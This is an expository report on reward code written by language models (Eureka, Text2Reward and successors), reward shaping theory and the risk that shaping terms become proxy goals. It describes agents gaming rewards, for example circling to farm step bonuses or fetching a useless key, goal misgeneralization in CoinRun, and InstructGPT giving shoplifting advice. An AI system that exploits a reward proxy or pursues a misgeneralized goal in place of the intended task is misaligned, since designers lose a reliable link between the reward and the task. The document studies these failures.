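# Reward code written by language models and the risk that its shaping terms become an agent's goals

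## Rewards, shaping and two ways an agent can end up with the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Researchers have mostly hand-written the rule that computes the reward. In a 2023 survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites those figures in making the case for having a large language model write rewards instead. Its system gives GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the code that describes a simulated environment and a short description of the task, and GPT-4 returns the reward as Python code.

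Reward code written by language models rarely rewards success alone. It usually adds smaller rewards for progress, such as bringing a hand near an object, so that the agent learns faster. Researchers call these additions shaping terms. The concern is that an agent may come to pursue what these terms reward, and keep doing so in conditions where it no longer serves the task.

### Reward, return and policy

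At each step the agent finds its environment in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses γ = 0.99 as an example. A reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away, so the agent does better by reaching it sooner. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no end. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

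In the standard set-up, the rewards are the only information the learning algorithm gets about what the designer wants the agent to do.

### A key, a door and a goal square

A reward is sparse if it is zero for almost every state and action, as when the agent earns something only on success, and dense if it gives feedback at many steps. DoorKey, a small task from the MiniGrid collection of grid worlds, illustrates the difference. A wall with a locked door divides a square board into two rooms. The agent starts in one room with a key and has to pick up the key, unlock the door and walk to a goal square in the other room. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes an 8×8 version in which the positions of the wall, door, key, agent and goal change every episode (one attempt at the task), and the agent sees only a patch of seven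 by seven tiles, mostly in front of it.

DoorKey normally has a sparse reward. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the reward for reaching the goal as 1 − 0.9·t/t_max, where t is the number of steps the agent took and t_max is the number allowed. An agent that reaches the goal in a tenth of the allowed time earns 0.91. An agent that fetches the key and opens the door but then runs out of time earns nothing, the same as an agent that spent the whole episode turning in place.

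This is why sparse rewards are hard to learn from. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every action earns zero reward, so the algorithm has no basis for preferring one action to another. The agent is also unlikely to reach the goal by luck. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that the pick-up action has an effect only in the very few states where the agent stands correctly in front of the key. The action that opens the door works in only one state, when the agent has the key and the door is directly ahead. An untrained agent acting at random has to do both, in that order, and then find the goal square.

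Shaping adds rewards where an agent would otherwise get none. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) introduces a dense-reward version of DoorKey that gives the agent 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. It also gives 0.01 for a step towards the current target and subtracts a similar amount for a step in the wrong direction, so the agent gets some signal from its first move.

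### Four things that "the goal" can mean

Talk of an agent's goal is ambiguous, and DoorKey is simple enough to pull the meanings apart.

- The intended objective is what the designer wants done. Here, let it be that the agent gets to the goal square by a short route, with the key and the door as mere means.
- The fitness function is the score by which the designer judges a finished policy, for instance the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the square.
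- The reward program is the code that computes the reward at each step of training, such as the dense version's payments for key, door, distance and goal.
- The goal that the trained policy appears to pursue is an observer's description of its behaviour.

The fitness function and the reward program are the easiest pair to confuse, but Ma and colleagues separate them in their formal statement of the problem. A(R) is the policy that a learning algorithm A produces when it trains on the reward R, and F is the fitness function. The designer, human or machine, must find the R that maximizes F(A(R)). R affects F(A(R)) only through the policy it produces, so the reward need not resemble the task, and a very odd reward is a good answer if it trains a successful policy.

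F is only a measure of the intended objective, and often a crude one. In the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks on which Ma and colleagues tested their system, it is a yes-or-no test of success. Even in DoorKey, F and the objective can differ. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) describes the task as "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal", but its check tests only whether the agent is on the goal square. On ordinary levels this makes no difference, because the agent can't get through the locked door without the key. If the door were already open, an agent that walked straight through to the goal would pass the check without following the instruction to use the key.

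### Misspecification and misgeneralization

Reward misspecification is a gap between the intended objective and the reward program, so that the program rewards behaviour the designer did not want. If the dense DoorKey program gave its 0.2 reward at every pick-up, and the agent could put the key down again, the agent could collect more reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. This can happen without any change in conditions.

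Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is entirely correct and the policy does well throughout training. After a distribution shift, a change between the situations met in training and those met afterwards, the policy still acts competently but pursues something other than the intended objective. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play the video game CoinRun. They rewarded the agents only for reaching a coin, which they always placed at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in their paper *CoinRun*, their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, hardly better than the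 55.50% of a script that only moved and jumped to the right.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the term as a failure in which the system is still capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour there fits some other goal and not the intended one. When they turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, and they classed that as a failure of capability. The distinction matters because the usual remedies for incompetence may backfire when the goal is wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that an agent that plans with a better model of its surroundings but a biased idea of what is valuable will plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

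Shah and colleagues do not require an agent to have an inner representation of a goal, or any "desire" to pursue it. An experimenter can therefore check for a goal using behaviour alone, but several goals may fit the same behaviour equally well.

With shaped rewards, the two failures are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Suppose an agent trained only on locked doors is put in a DoorKey level where the door is already open, and it fetches the key anyway. Say the direct route to the goal takes 10 steps, while the route by way of the key takes 20, with the pick-up at step 5. Let γ be 0.99 and the reward for reaching the goal be 1, and ignore the small distance rewards. The direct route then has a return of 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 and the detour 0.99²⁰ = 0.818. If the agent was trained on a reward for the goal alone, the detour only loses reward, so this is (mild) goal misgeneralization.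 If it was trained on the dense program, the detour also collects 0.2 × 0.99⁵ = 0.190 for the key, which brings its return to 1.008. Fetching the useless key now earns more than going straight to the goal, so the fault lies in the reward. Potential-based shaping terms provably leave the optimal policies unchanged, but a flat bonus for a key can change them, as it does here.

The diagnosis also depends on the length of the detour. If the agent still picks up the key at step 5 but the whole detour takes 34 steps, the dense program gives the detour 0.901, just under the 0.904 it gives the direct route, so fetching the key is misgeneralization again.

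Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two faults by how the failing policy scores on the reward function, with a high score indicating misspecification and a low one misgeneralization. They add that a misspecified reward can go unnoticed throughout training and cause failures only under a distribution shift, as the key bonus does in the open-door level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that both faults can occur together, when an imperfect reward trains a policy that also generalizes badly.

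The test requires knowing how the reward function would have scored the behavior, which is sometimes unclear. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They leave open whether the cause was misgeneralization or faulty feedback. The model may have learned to be informative from innocent questions and then answered harmful ones the same way, which would be misgeneralization. But the people who compared its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice too, in which case the feedback was at fault.

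### What counts as a proxy goal

"Reach the right-hand end" was a proxy goal for "get the coin" in CoinRun, and "take the key, then reach the square" is a proxy goal for "reach the square" in the open-door level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) treats a goal as a reward function. It defines a proxy goal as one whose optimal behaviour is similar to the true goal's in most training situations but radically different in some new ones.

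They then sort levels (particular layouts of the environment) by whether training in them could correct the error. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training there can never penalize optimal pursuit of the proxy. A level is distinguishing, by a margin C, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best achievable return under the true goal. The dangerous shift is from training, where the share α of distinguishing levels is close to zero, to deployment, where their share β is close to one.

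Every locked-door level is non-distinguishing for "take the key, then reach the square", because all routes need the key. The open-door level above distinguishes the two goals, but only by about 0.086 (0.904 versus 0.818). "Hold the key" alone is not a proxy in this strict sense, because an agent could satisfy it on any level by picking up the key and standing still. A single shaping term will often fail the definition for the same reason. A compound of the shaping term and the real task is more likely to meet it.

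### Two questions about reward code

A learned reward model is a neural network trained on preferences, demonstrations or labels to output a reward. One example is MineCLIP, which was trained on a large collection of videos with text to estimate whether recent frames of Minecraft match a goal stated in words. A reward program is executable code that computes the reward at each step from state and action variables. In this report, a language model writes that code.

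To audit a reward function is to find out, by reading, calculating or testing, what it rewards. One question is whether this is easier for reward programs than for learned reward models. The sums for the open-door level were a small audit that needed only two reward values from the program and a discount factor. Real programs have more terms, which depend on continuous quantities such as angles and velocities, and it is much less clear that anyone can do the equivalent sums for them.

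The other question is whether shaping terms give agents new goals that they pursue instead of the intended one when conditions change. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the intended objective, for instance because the proxies are denser. Shaping terms are designed to be dense, so they may become such proxies. But the CoinRun agents in that study learned a proxy without any shaping terms, so at most, shaping may make the problem worse or steer agents towards particular proxies.

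Whether people can audit a reward and which goal a policy learns from it are separate questions. The CoinRun reward is 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. Anyone can read it in full and find nothing wrong with it, yet the agents still ran past the coin. Conversely, a policy trained on a reward model that nobody can read might happen to generalize as its designers hoped. Reading the reward program can reveal a misspecified reward before training starts, but finding out which goal the policy has learned requires examining the policy, preferably in situations where the candidate goals call for different behaviour.

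## How language models write reward programs

Systems that use language models to write rewards differ mainly in how much of the program the model may write. At one end, people write every reward term in advance and the model only sets numbers. At the other, the model writes the whole program, and an automatic search keeps the version that trains the most successful agent. Three designs from 2023 cover this range. All three used GPT-4, so their scores are outdated, but later systems still build on them, especially on Eureka.

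### Setting the numbers in terms that people wrote

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the model the least freedom. They first wrote a library of terms, each of which measures how far some quantity is from a target value. The reward is minus the weighted sum of these errors:

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here rᵢ is the error, ψᵢ is the target, wᵢ is a weight, and nᵢ turns the error into a nonnegative number that is smallest when the error is zero. For a robot's body height h, for example, the error is h − ψ, where ψ is the desired height. The language model sets the targets and can change a weight or switch a term off, but it can't add a new kind of term.

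GPT-4 writes the reward program in two steps. The first prompt contains a form that describes a motion in ordinary sentences, with blanks for things like the height and pitch of a four-legged robot's torso and how high to lift each foot. GPT-4 fills in the blanks. The second prompt lists the functions that set the reward terms, and GPT-4 turns the completed form into calls to those functions.

Much of the shaping therefore comes from the people who wrote the form. For the robot arm, the form begins with a sentence about which object the palm should move close to, so every completed form specifies an approach term. Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write the function calls directly from the instruction, without the form. For the task of opening a drawer, its code often rewarded an open drawer but omitted the term that brings the hand to the handle.

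The system chooses actions with a planner instead of a trained policy, so there is no training phase in which an agent could pick up a proxy goal. The planner simulates a short stretch of the future, finds the actions with the highest total reward, starts to carry them out and then plans again. If conditions change, it still optimizes the same reward, and a wrong result points to the reward or to the planner's limits.

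Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 tasks, nine for a simulated four-legged robot and eight for a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. They generated ten reward specifications per task and ran each one 50 times. The system solved 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the model combined ready-made skills. Yu and colleagues describe the fixed set of terms as a limitation because it can't express, for example, a reward that changes over time.

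### Writing dense code from a description

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write the reward as free-form Python. The prompt includes a compact summary of the environment, which experts write as Python classes. The summary lists what the reward code may use, such as the position of a cube, the speeds of the robot's joints, or a function that checks whether the gripper is holding an object.

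For manipulation tasks, the prompt also lists the usual parts of a reward: the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's current state and its goal state, a penalty on the robot's actions, and optional constraints. So GPT-4 adds shaping terms at least partly because the prompt lists them. The system runs the code and sends any error messages back to GPT-4. This feedback cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the finished program.

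Xie and colleagues compared these programs with expert-written ones on 17 manipulation tasks. On 13 of them, the generated rewards roughly matched or beat the experts' on success rate and speed of learning. The researchers also had GPT-4 write rewards for six locomotion skills that had no expert reward, such as making a one-legged hopper do a backflip or a four-legged "ant" wave a leg. They watched 100 attempts at each skill and judged between 94 and 100 of them successful.

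In one version of the method, the prompt also includes a worked example, the most similar task in a library together with its reward code. GPT-4 probably copied some reward values from these examples. Its program for Pick Cube, a task in which the robot moves a cube to a target position, gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp, the same values as the experts' program for Lift Cube, a similar task. Its program for Lift Cube gives 5 and 1, the same values as the experts' program for Pick Cube. Xie and colleagues note that the generated Pick Cube program resembles the experts' in structure but has different weights, and they instead take this as a sign that language models can tune a reward's numbers.

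Text2Reward can also revise a program after feedback from a person. The person sees a video of the trained policy and its learning curve but not the code, so they check the policy's behavior in training conditions without auditing the reward. When GPT-4 was told to make the ant lie down, it wrote a reward that trained the ant to lie the wrong way up. The user pointed this out in plain words, GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and the next policy lay down as intended. On Stack Cube, a harder task, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% when the prompt for the first program included a worked example, and by less when it didn't.

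### Searching over whole programs

Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues built, needs neither a form nor a summary by experts. It works as follows.

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent observes. GPT-4 receives this code with the task description and some general tips on writing rewards.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of one another. Some of them don't run, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 did.
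3. The system trains one policy on each working program and scores that policy with the fitness function.
4. It takes the program with the highest score and compiles a summary of its training, which lists the value of every reward term, the fitness score and the episode length at regular intervals. Ma and colleagues call this reward reflection.
5. GPT-4 receives the winning program and the summary, and writes 16 new programs.

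Each search lasts five iterations, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches from scratch for each task, generating up to 400 programs per task. GPT-4 receives only the best program from the latest iteration and its summary, but the system stores the best program from all iterations so far and returns it at the end.

Reward reflection is possible because the prompt requires every program to output each reward term as well as the total. In one example, the task was to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible. An early program had a tracking term that stayed at zero throughout training, so GPT-4 dropped it and added a reward for torso height. In the next summary, the reward for speed climbed from about 1 to over 200 while the reward for height stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that the height term had little effect, rescaled both terms and added a penalty for energetic actions. The fitness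 score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks and report that it outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of them. That figure seems to include ties. Their breakdown has Eureka matching or exceeding the experts on all nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator's own collection and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%. The average normalized gain over the experts was 52%, after they capped each task's score at three times the experts' level so that a few outliers wouldn't dominate. (The scale runs from 0 for a policy trained directly on the fitness function to 1 for one trained on the experts' reward.)

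The comparison is biased in both directions. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka's program was selected through a long search using the fitness function, and the experts' program was not. When Ma and colleagues gave Eureka the experts' reward as a starting point, a single iteration raised the success rate from 11% to 91% in one task, where two hands pour water from a kettle into a bucket.

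They also tested which parts of the design matter. When GPT-4 saw only the fitness scores, without reward reflection, the average normalized score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots. Writing 32 programs at once, with no revision, gave worse results than writing two rounds of 16.

### How Eureka's rewards compare with human ones

GPT-4 might have just rewritten familiar rewards in new code. To check, Ma and colleagues took all the transitions (single steps from one state to the next) from a training run on a Eureka reward. They calculated both the Eureka reward and the human-written reward for each transition, then the Pearson correlation between the two, which runs from −1 to 1. They did this only for the Isaac tasks.

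Most of the correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though the Eureka reward trained a much better policy. One reward for turning an object in a robot hand had a correlation of −0.26 and a normalized score of 1.45. Another, for opening a cabinet drawer, had a correlation of −0.30 and a score of 11.98.

These results are good evidence that GPT-4 did more than copy. They are much weaker evidence that the policies pursue different goals, because the method compares rewards one step at a time. A potential-based shaping term, for example, can lower the correlation without changing the optimal policies. Two rewards could also match on nearly every transition but differ in the few states that determine the best policy. The transitions came from training, so the correlations don't measure how the rewards would compare in new situations.

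### The usual parts of a generated program

The published programs have much in common, whichever system produced them. The table lists the usual kinds of term. The first four examples come from Text2Reward's programs for Lift Cube, and the last from Eureka's program for the running humanoid.

| Kind of term | What it rewards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success bonus | Being in the finished state | 5 when the cube is at the required height and the robot is still |
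| Distance term | Closing the gap to an object or target | 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance from gripper to cube |
| Milestone bonus | Reaching an intermediate stage | 1 at each step while the gripper holds the cube |
| Effort or smoothness penalty | Small or gentle actions | −0.01 times the size of the action |
| Survival bonus | Every step without a failure | About 3.3 per step for an upright torso |

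A survival bonus rarely appears under that name in a reward program. The humanoid's reward for torso height works like one because the robot keeps collecting it while it stays upright. A constant added at every step has the same effect if failure ends the episode early.

The success bonus is often missing. Text2Reward's programs for Lift Cube and Pick Cube lack one when GPT-4 writes them without a worked example, and so do Eureka's programs for the humanoid and the drawer. These programs consist entirely of dense terms, and only the fitness function tests for success directly. This makes it hard to separate the shaping terms from the "real" reward. For example, a reward for lifting the cube towards the target height guides learning, but it is also the only part of the code that expresses the task.

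Milestone bonuses in these programs usually recur. In the Lift Cube program with the success bonus, the robot gets 1 at every step on which it holds the cube, rather than once for picking it up. If it grips the cube without lifting it, it gets about 2.24 per step: 1 for being close to the cube, 1 for the grasp and 0.24 for a cube that is still 20 centimetres too low. The success bonus has to make lifting the cube more rewarding than this, and a bonus of 5 does, because the other terms add up to at most 3.

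The model also has to choose numbers that balance the terms against each other, the simplest of which are weights. Text2Reward's other Lift Cube program, written without a worked example, has a term labelled as keeping the cube at the goal height, but its formula adds 0.1 for every metre the cube rises above that height. This does no harm, because another term subtracts 0.4 for every metre the cube is above or below the goal height, so lifting it too high still lowers the total reward by 0.3 per metre. If the two weights were swapped, the reward would increase the higher the robot lifted the cube.

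Temperatures are harder to judge by eye. They are constants inside an exponential, such as the T in exp(x/T), and Eureka's prompt suggests such formulas to keep rewards in a fixed range. When GPT-4 rescaled the humanoid's reward, it raised the temperature for speed from 1 to 5 and for height from 1 to 10. At a speed of 5 metres per second, the speed reward drops from e⁵ = 148 to e¹ = 2.7, and at a torso height of 1.2 metres, the height reward drops from 3.3 to 1.1. These edits barely change the code, but they raise the height term from 2% to 29% of the two terms' sum.

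In Eureka's reward program for opening a drawer, one term can far outweigh the others. The program adds a term for the hand's nearness to the handle, a term for the fingers' nearness to it, and exp(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open. Neither of the first two terms can exceed 1, while the third is about 2,400 at x = 0.39, where the fitness function counts the drawer as open. The first two terms may help the robot find the handle, but they add very little to the total once the drawer is well open.

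### What the search selects for

Eureka tests each reward program only as a whole. It keeps a program if the policy trained on it scores higher than the others in the training simulator, so a term remains as long as it is part of the programs Eureka keeps. Eureka does not test what the term would reward outside that simulator.

Suppose Eureka wrote a reward for DoorKey, with locked doors in every training level and the share of successful episodes as the fitness function. A bonus for picking up the key would help agents learn, so the search would tend to keep it. The bonus can also cause an agent to fetch the key when the door is already open, but this detour would never occur in training. Even if some training levels had open doors, an agent that fetched the key first would still reach the goal in time, so the detour wouldn't lower the success rate.

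The search does remove some bad terms. If the agent could earn more by picking up and dropping the key all day than by finishing, the success rate would collapse and the program would lose to its rivals. This is a real advantage over writing a reward once and hoping for the best. But it protects only against errors that lower the fitness score during training. An error that has no effect on the score there, or even raises it, passes through. (DrEureka, a successor built for transferring policies from simulation to real robots, has to deal with conditions that the simulator gets wrong.)

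Reward reflection may also create a bias against terms that matter only outside the training conditions. Under the prompt's instructions, GPT-4 should consider rescaling, rewriting or discarding a term if its values stay nearly the same throughout training. This is sensible for a term meant to guide learning, like the humanoid's tracking term. But in a simulator without people, a penalty for hitting a person would also stay at zero throughout training, and GPT-4 would have the same reason to discard it.

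Luck also affects which terms survive. Eureka trains a single policy on each candidate, and results in reinforcement learning vary considerably between runs of the same program. The best of 16 scores therefore probably reflects both a good program and a lucky run. When the humanoid's score rose from 3.79 to 4.37, GPT-4 had changed two temperatures and added an energy penalty at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the score whether the penalty helped, did nothing or did slight damage. Ma and colleagues retrain the final program five times before they report its score, which gives a fairer estimate for the whole program but doesn't separate the effects of its terms.

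Even in the training conditions, the fitness function can miss part of what people want. For the humanoid, it measures only forward progress. Ma and colleagues therefore ran a version of Eureka that replaced the automatic summary with a person's description, in everyday language, of what was wrong with the robot's gait. GPT-4 wrote one new program per round. They then showed 20 students who were not involved in the research two videos in random order, one of the policy from this version and one of the policy from Eureka's best original reward. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human feedback, although it ran a bit slower and so would have ranked lower by the fitness function alone. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

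This small study used one robot in one simulator, and viewers judged how the running looked. It still shows that the search can rank one reward best when viewers prefer the behavior another produces, and that feedback in words can correct this if the fault is visible on video.

### Newer systems and a test with a newer model

Eureka's main results used a March 2023 version of GPT-4. In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report something close to a replication with a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. They ran Eureka on six of the Isaac tasks as a baseline for their own system. Eureka's average normalized score was 1.46, where 1 is the level of the experts' rewards.

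The results behind this average vary by task. Eureka beat the experts' rewards on four tasks, scored slightly below them on Anymal, in which a four-legged robot has to follow target speeds, and scored clearly below them (4.93 against 6.94) on ShadowHand, in which a robot hand turns an object. In the original study, Eureka had at least matched the experts on every Isaac task. Much of the average also comes from the drawer task, where the experts' reward does so badly (0.12 on a scale that ends at 1) that Eureka's 0.38 counts as a normalized score of 3.1. Without that task, Eureka's average is 1.13. So the basic result holds up with another model, but the margin is small on most of these tasks. A further caveat is that Chang and colleagues were testing a competitor to Eureka.

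In the same experiment, agents learned little without shaping terms. Policies that Chang and colleagues trained on a sparse task signal alone scored 0.05 on ShadowHand and zero on the drawer.

Chang and colleagues' own system keeps the five best programs found so far, whereas Eureka shows the model only the latest winner, even if that winner is worse than an earlier one. It also uses separate prompts to have the model try unfamiliar terms, cautiously repair the best program, or combine two good programs. These changes raised the average to 2.49, or 1.36 without the drawer task. The system still chooses between programs by the task metric, so the earlier points about what survives the search apply here too. A stronger search over the same fitness function may find more terms that work only in the training simulator, though Chang and colleagues didn't test for that.

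Other recent work aims to improve the search or reduce the computation it needs. *RF-Agent* (2026) treats reward writing as a tree search, in which the system chooses which earlier programs to develop further. It still has to train a policy for each candidate, and *RF-Agent* names the computation this takes as its main limitation. *EvoNav* (2026), a system for robot navigation, reduces training by filtering candidates in stages. It first scores each reward program on recorded trajectories, without training anything, then tests those that pass in lightweight simulations, and trains full policies only for the most promising. The first stage evaluates the reward itself, which Eureka never does, but only on the kinds of behaviour that appear in the recordings.

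*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) makes a larger change by removing the predefined fitness function. Cardenoso and Caarls object that Eureka automates the reward but still relies on people to define success, which can be just as difficult. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives only a plain-language description of the robot and the task, without source code. Language models write candidate rewards, and the system trains policies on them and records what happens. Language models then use the task description to choose which quantities to measure, and rank the candidates by those measurements.

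Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to Eureka's or better, including with cheaper language models. They also found that the average candidate fails, so a user has to run the whole process several times to get a good reward. Chang and colleagues also saw a large spread in Eureka's ShadowHand scores, with a mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 2.3.

LEARN-Opt makes it possible to write rewards for tasks that have no metric, but it removes a check that Eureka has. In Eureka, people define success separately from the reward, so a reward program based on a misreading of the task will usually train policies that score badly. In LEARN-Opt, a language model derives both the reward and the measure of success from the same description. If the model wrongly interprets "make the robot lie down" as lying on its back, it can write both a reward and a metric for that posture, and the resulting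 policy will get a high score.

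## Which shaping terms change the best behaviour and which do not

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the shaping term gave a reward whenever the bicycle headed towards the goal and had no matching penalty for heading the other way. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

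Klassen (2016), in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a total of 1. An agent that repeats this forever therefore collects more reward than any agent that reaches the goal.

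Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the shaping, so the agent has no reason to loop. Potential-based shaping generalizes this fix.

### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions to a reward leave the optimal policies alone. They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent's task, in which each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a, and shaping replaces R with R + F. The shaping term F is potential-based if there is a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state so that

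F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For any Φ the designer chooses, a policy is optimal under R + F exactly when it is optimal under R. This theorem holds without further conditions if there are finitely many states and γ is below 1. If γ = 1, the process must have an end state that yields no further reward and that every policy is certain to reach.

The proof that such shaping is safe takes a few lines. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted shaping rewards add up to

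(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. After N steps, only the two ends of this telescoping sum remain:

total shaping = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the process never ends and γ is below 1, the first part shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that this holds for all policies, so one that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is nearly optimal, by the same margin, under the original. This is useful because training rarely finds an exact optimum.

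Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that when episodes end, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can change the optimal policy, because the agent's actions affect where the episode ends. In his example, an agent can end the episode in one state for a reward of 100 or in another for a reward of 0, but the designer has mistakenly given the first state a potential of 10 and the second a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential zero, the first ending yields 100 + 10γ and the second yields 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

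Grześ's remedy is to set Φ to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if it ends only because time ran out. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it. This final correction cancels any shaping reward the agent gained by reaching a high potential, or any it lost by reaching a low one. A program that rewards changes in potential but omits the correction is not fully potential-based.

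Conversely, the lecture notes *Inverse RL* state that if F is not potential-based, there are transition dynamics and a task reward for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R. (Another set of course notes, *Reward Shaping*, credits Porteus with a result similar to Ng and colleagues' as early as 1975.) The telescoping sum suggests why. With potential-based shaping, two routes of the same length between the same two states collect the same total. If F instead gives one route 0.3 more than the other, a task can be designed in which the agent must choose between them and the task's own reward favours the other route by 0.1. The shaping outweighs that difference, so the agent takes the wrong route.

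The converse is that F does harm in some task, which may not be the task at hand. Ng and colleagues accordingly say only that other transformations may yield suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their work by describing all the transformations that preserve optimal policies in a given task. So a term that fails the test isn't necessarily faulty, but somebody has to work out what it does in that task.

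### When circling beats finishing

Suppose a reward program for DoorKey gives a small bonus b for every forward step, perhaps to encourage the agent to explore. An agent that never finishes, and steps forward on a fraction f of its moves, earns f·b per move on average. Ignoring the step limit, its return is about

f·b + γf·b + γ²f·b + … = f·b/(1 − γ)

An agent next to the goal square can step onto it, collect the goal reward R and end the episode, or it can turn away and circle forever. Circling is better if f·b/(1 − γ) is greater than R.

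In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used γ = 0.99 and found a generated program with b = 0.02 on which an agent learned to walk in circles. If R is 0.94, the value the usual DoorKey formula gives an agent that needs a fifteenth of the allowed time, the return from circling is 0.02f/0.01 = 2f, which exceeds R once f is above about 0.47. Counting the bonus for the last step onto the goal square raises the threshold only to 0.48.

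An agent can easily do better than that. If it walks around a block of four squares, it alternates between stepping and turning, so f is 0.5 and the return is about 1. A slightly larger loop, with two steps for every turn, has an f of 0.67 and a return of 1.33. If the code checks only which action the agent chose, not whether it moved, the agent can face a wall and choose "forward" every time, which gives an f of 1 and a return of 2, more than twice the value of the goal.

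Starting further from the goal doesn't change whether circling earns more reward than reaching the goal, as long as the agent steps forward equally often in both cases. It collects the same bonuses on the way to the goal as it would by circling for that long, so the comparison comes down to the same inequality. A generous step limit makes little difference either. With 500 steps left, an agent at γ = 0.99 can still collect over 99% of what it would get by circling forever.

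Whether circling is worth more than reaching the goal depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, circling is worth at most 0.2, so little compared with the goal that the bonus is harmless. At γ = 0.999, circling is worth more than reaching the goal if the agent steps forward on at least about one move in twenty. The discount factor is usually set in the learning algorithm, not the reward program, so someone who reads only the program can't tell which behaviour is worth more.

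### A key bonus and the deductions that cancel it

A one-time bonus is much safer than a bonus at every step. Take the 0.2 that the dense version of DoorKey gives for the key, and suppose the agent can earn it only once per episode. To make this potential-based, let Φ be 0.2 once the agent has picked up the key and 0 before that, and set it to 0 when the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, the formula then produces three kinds of payment:

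- At the pick-up, the agent gets 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.198.
- On every later step before the end, it gets 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.002.
- On the last step, it gets 0 − 0.2 = −0.2.

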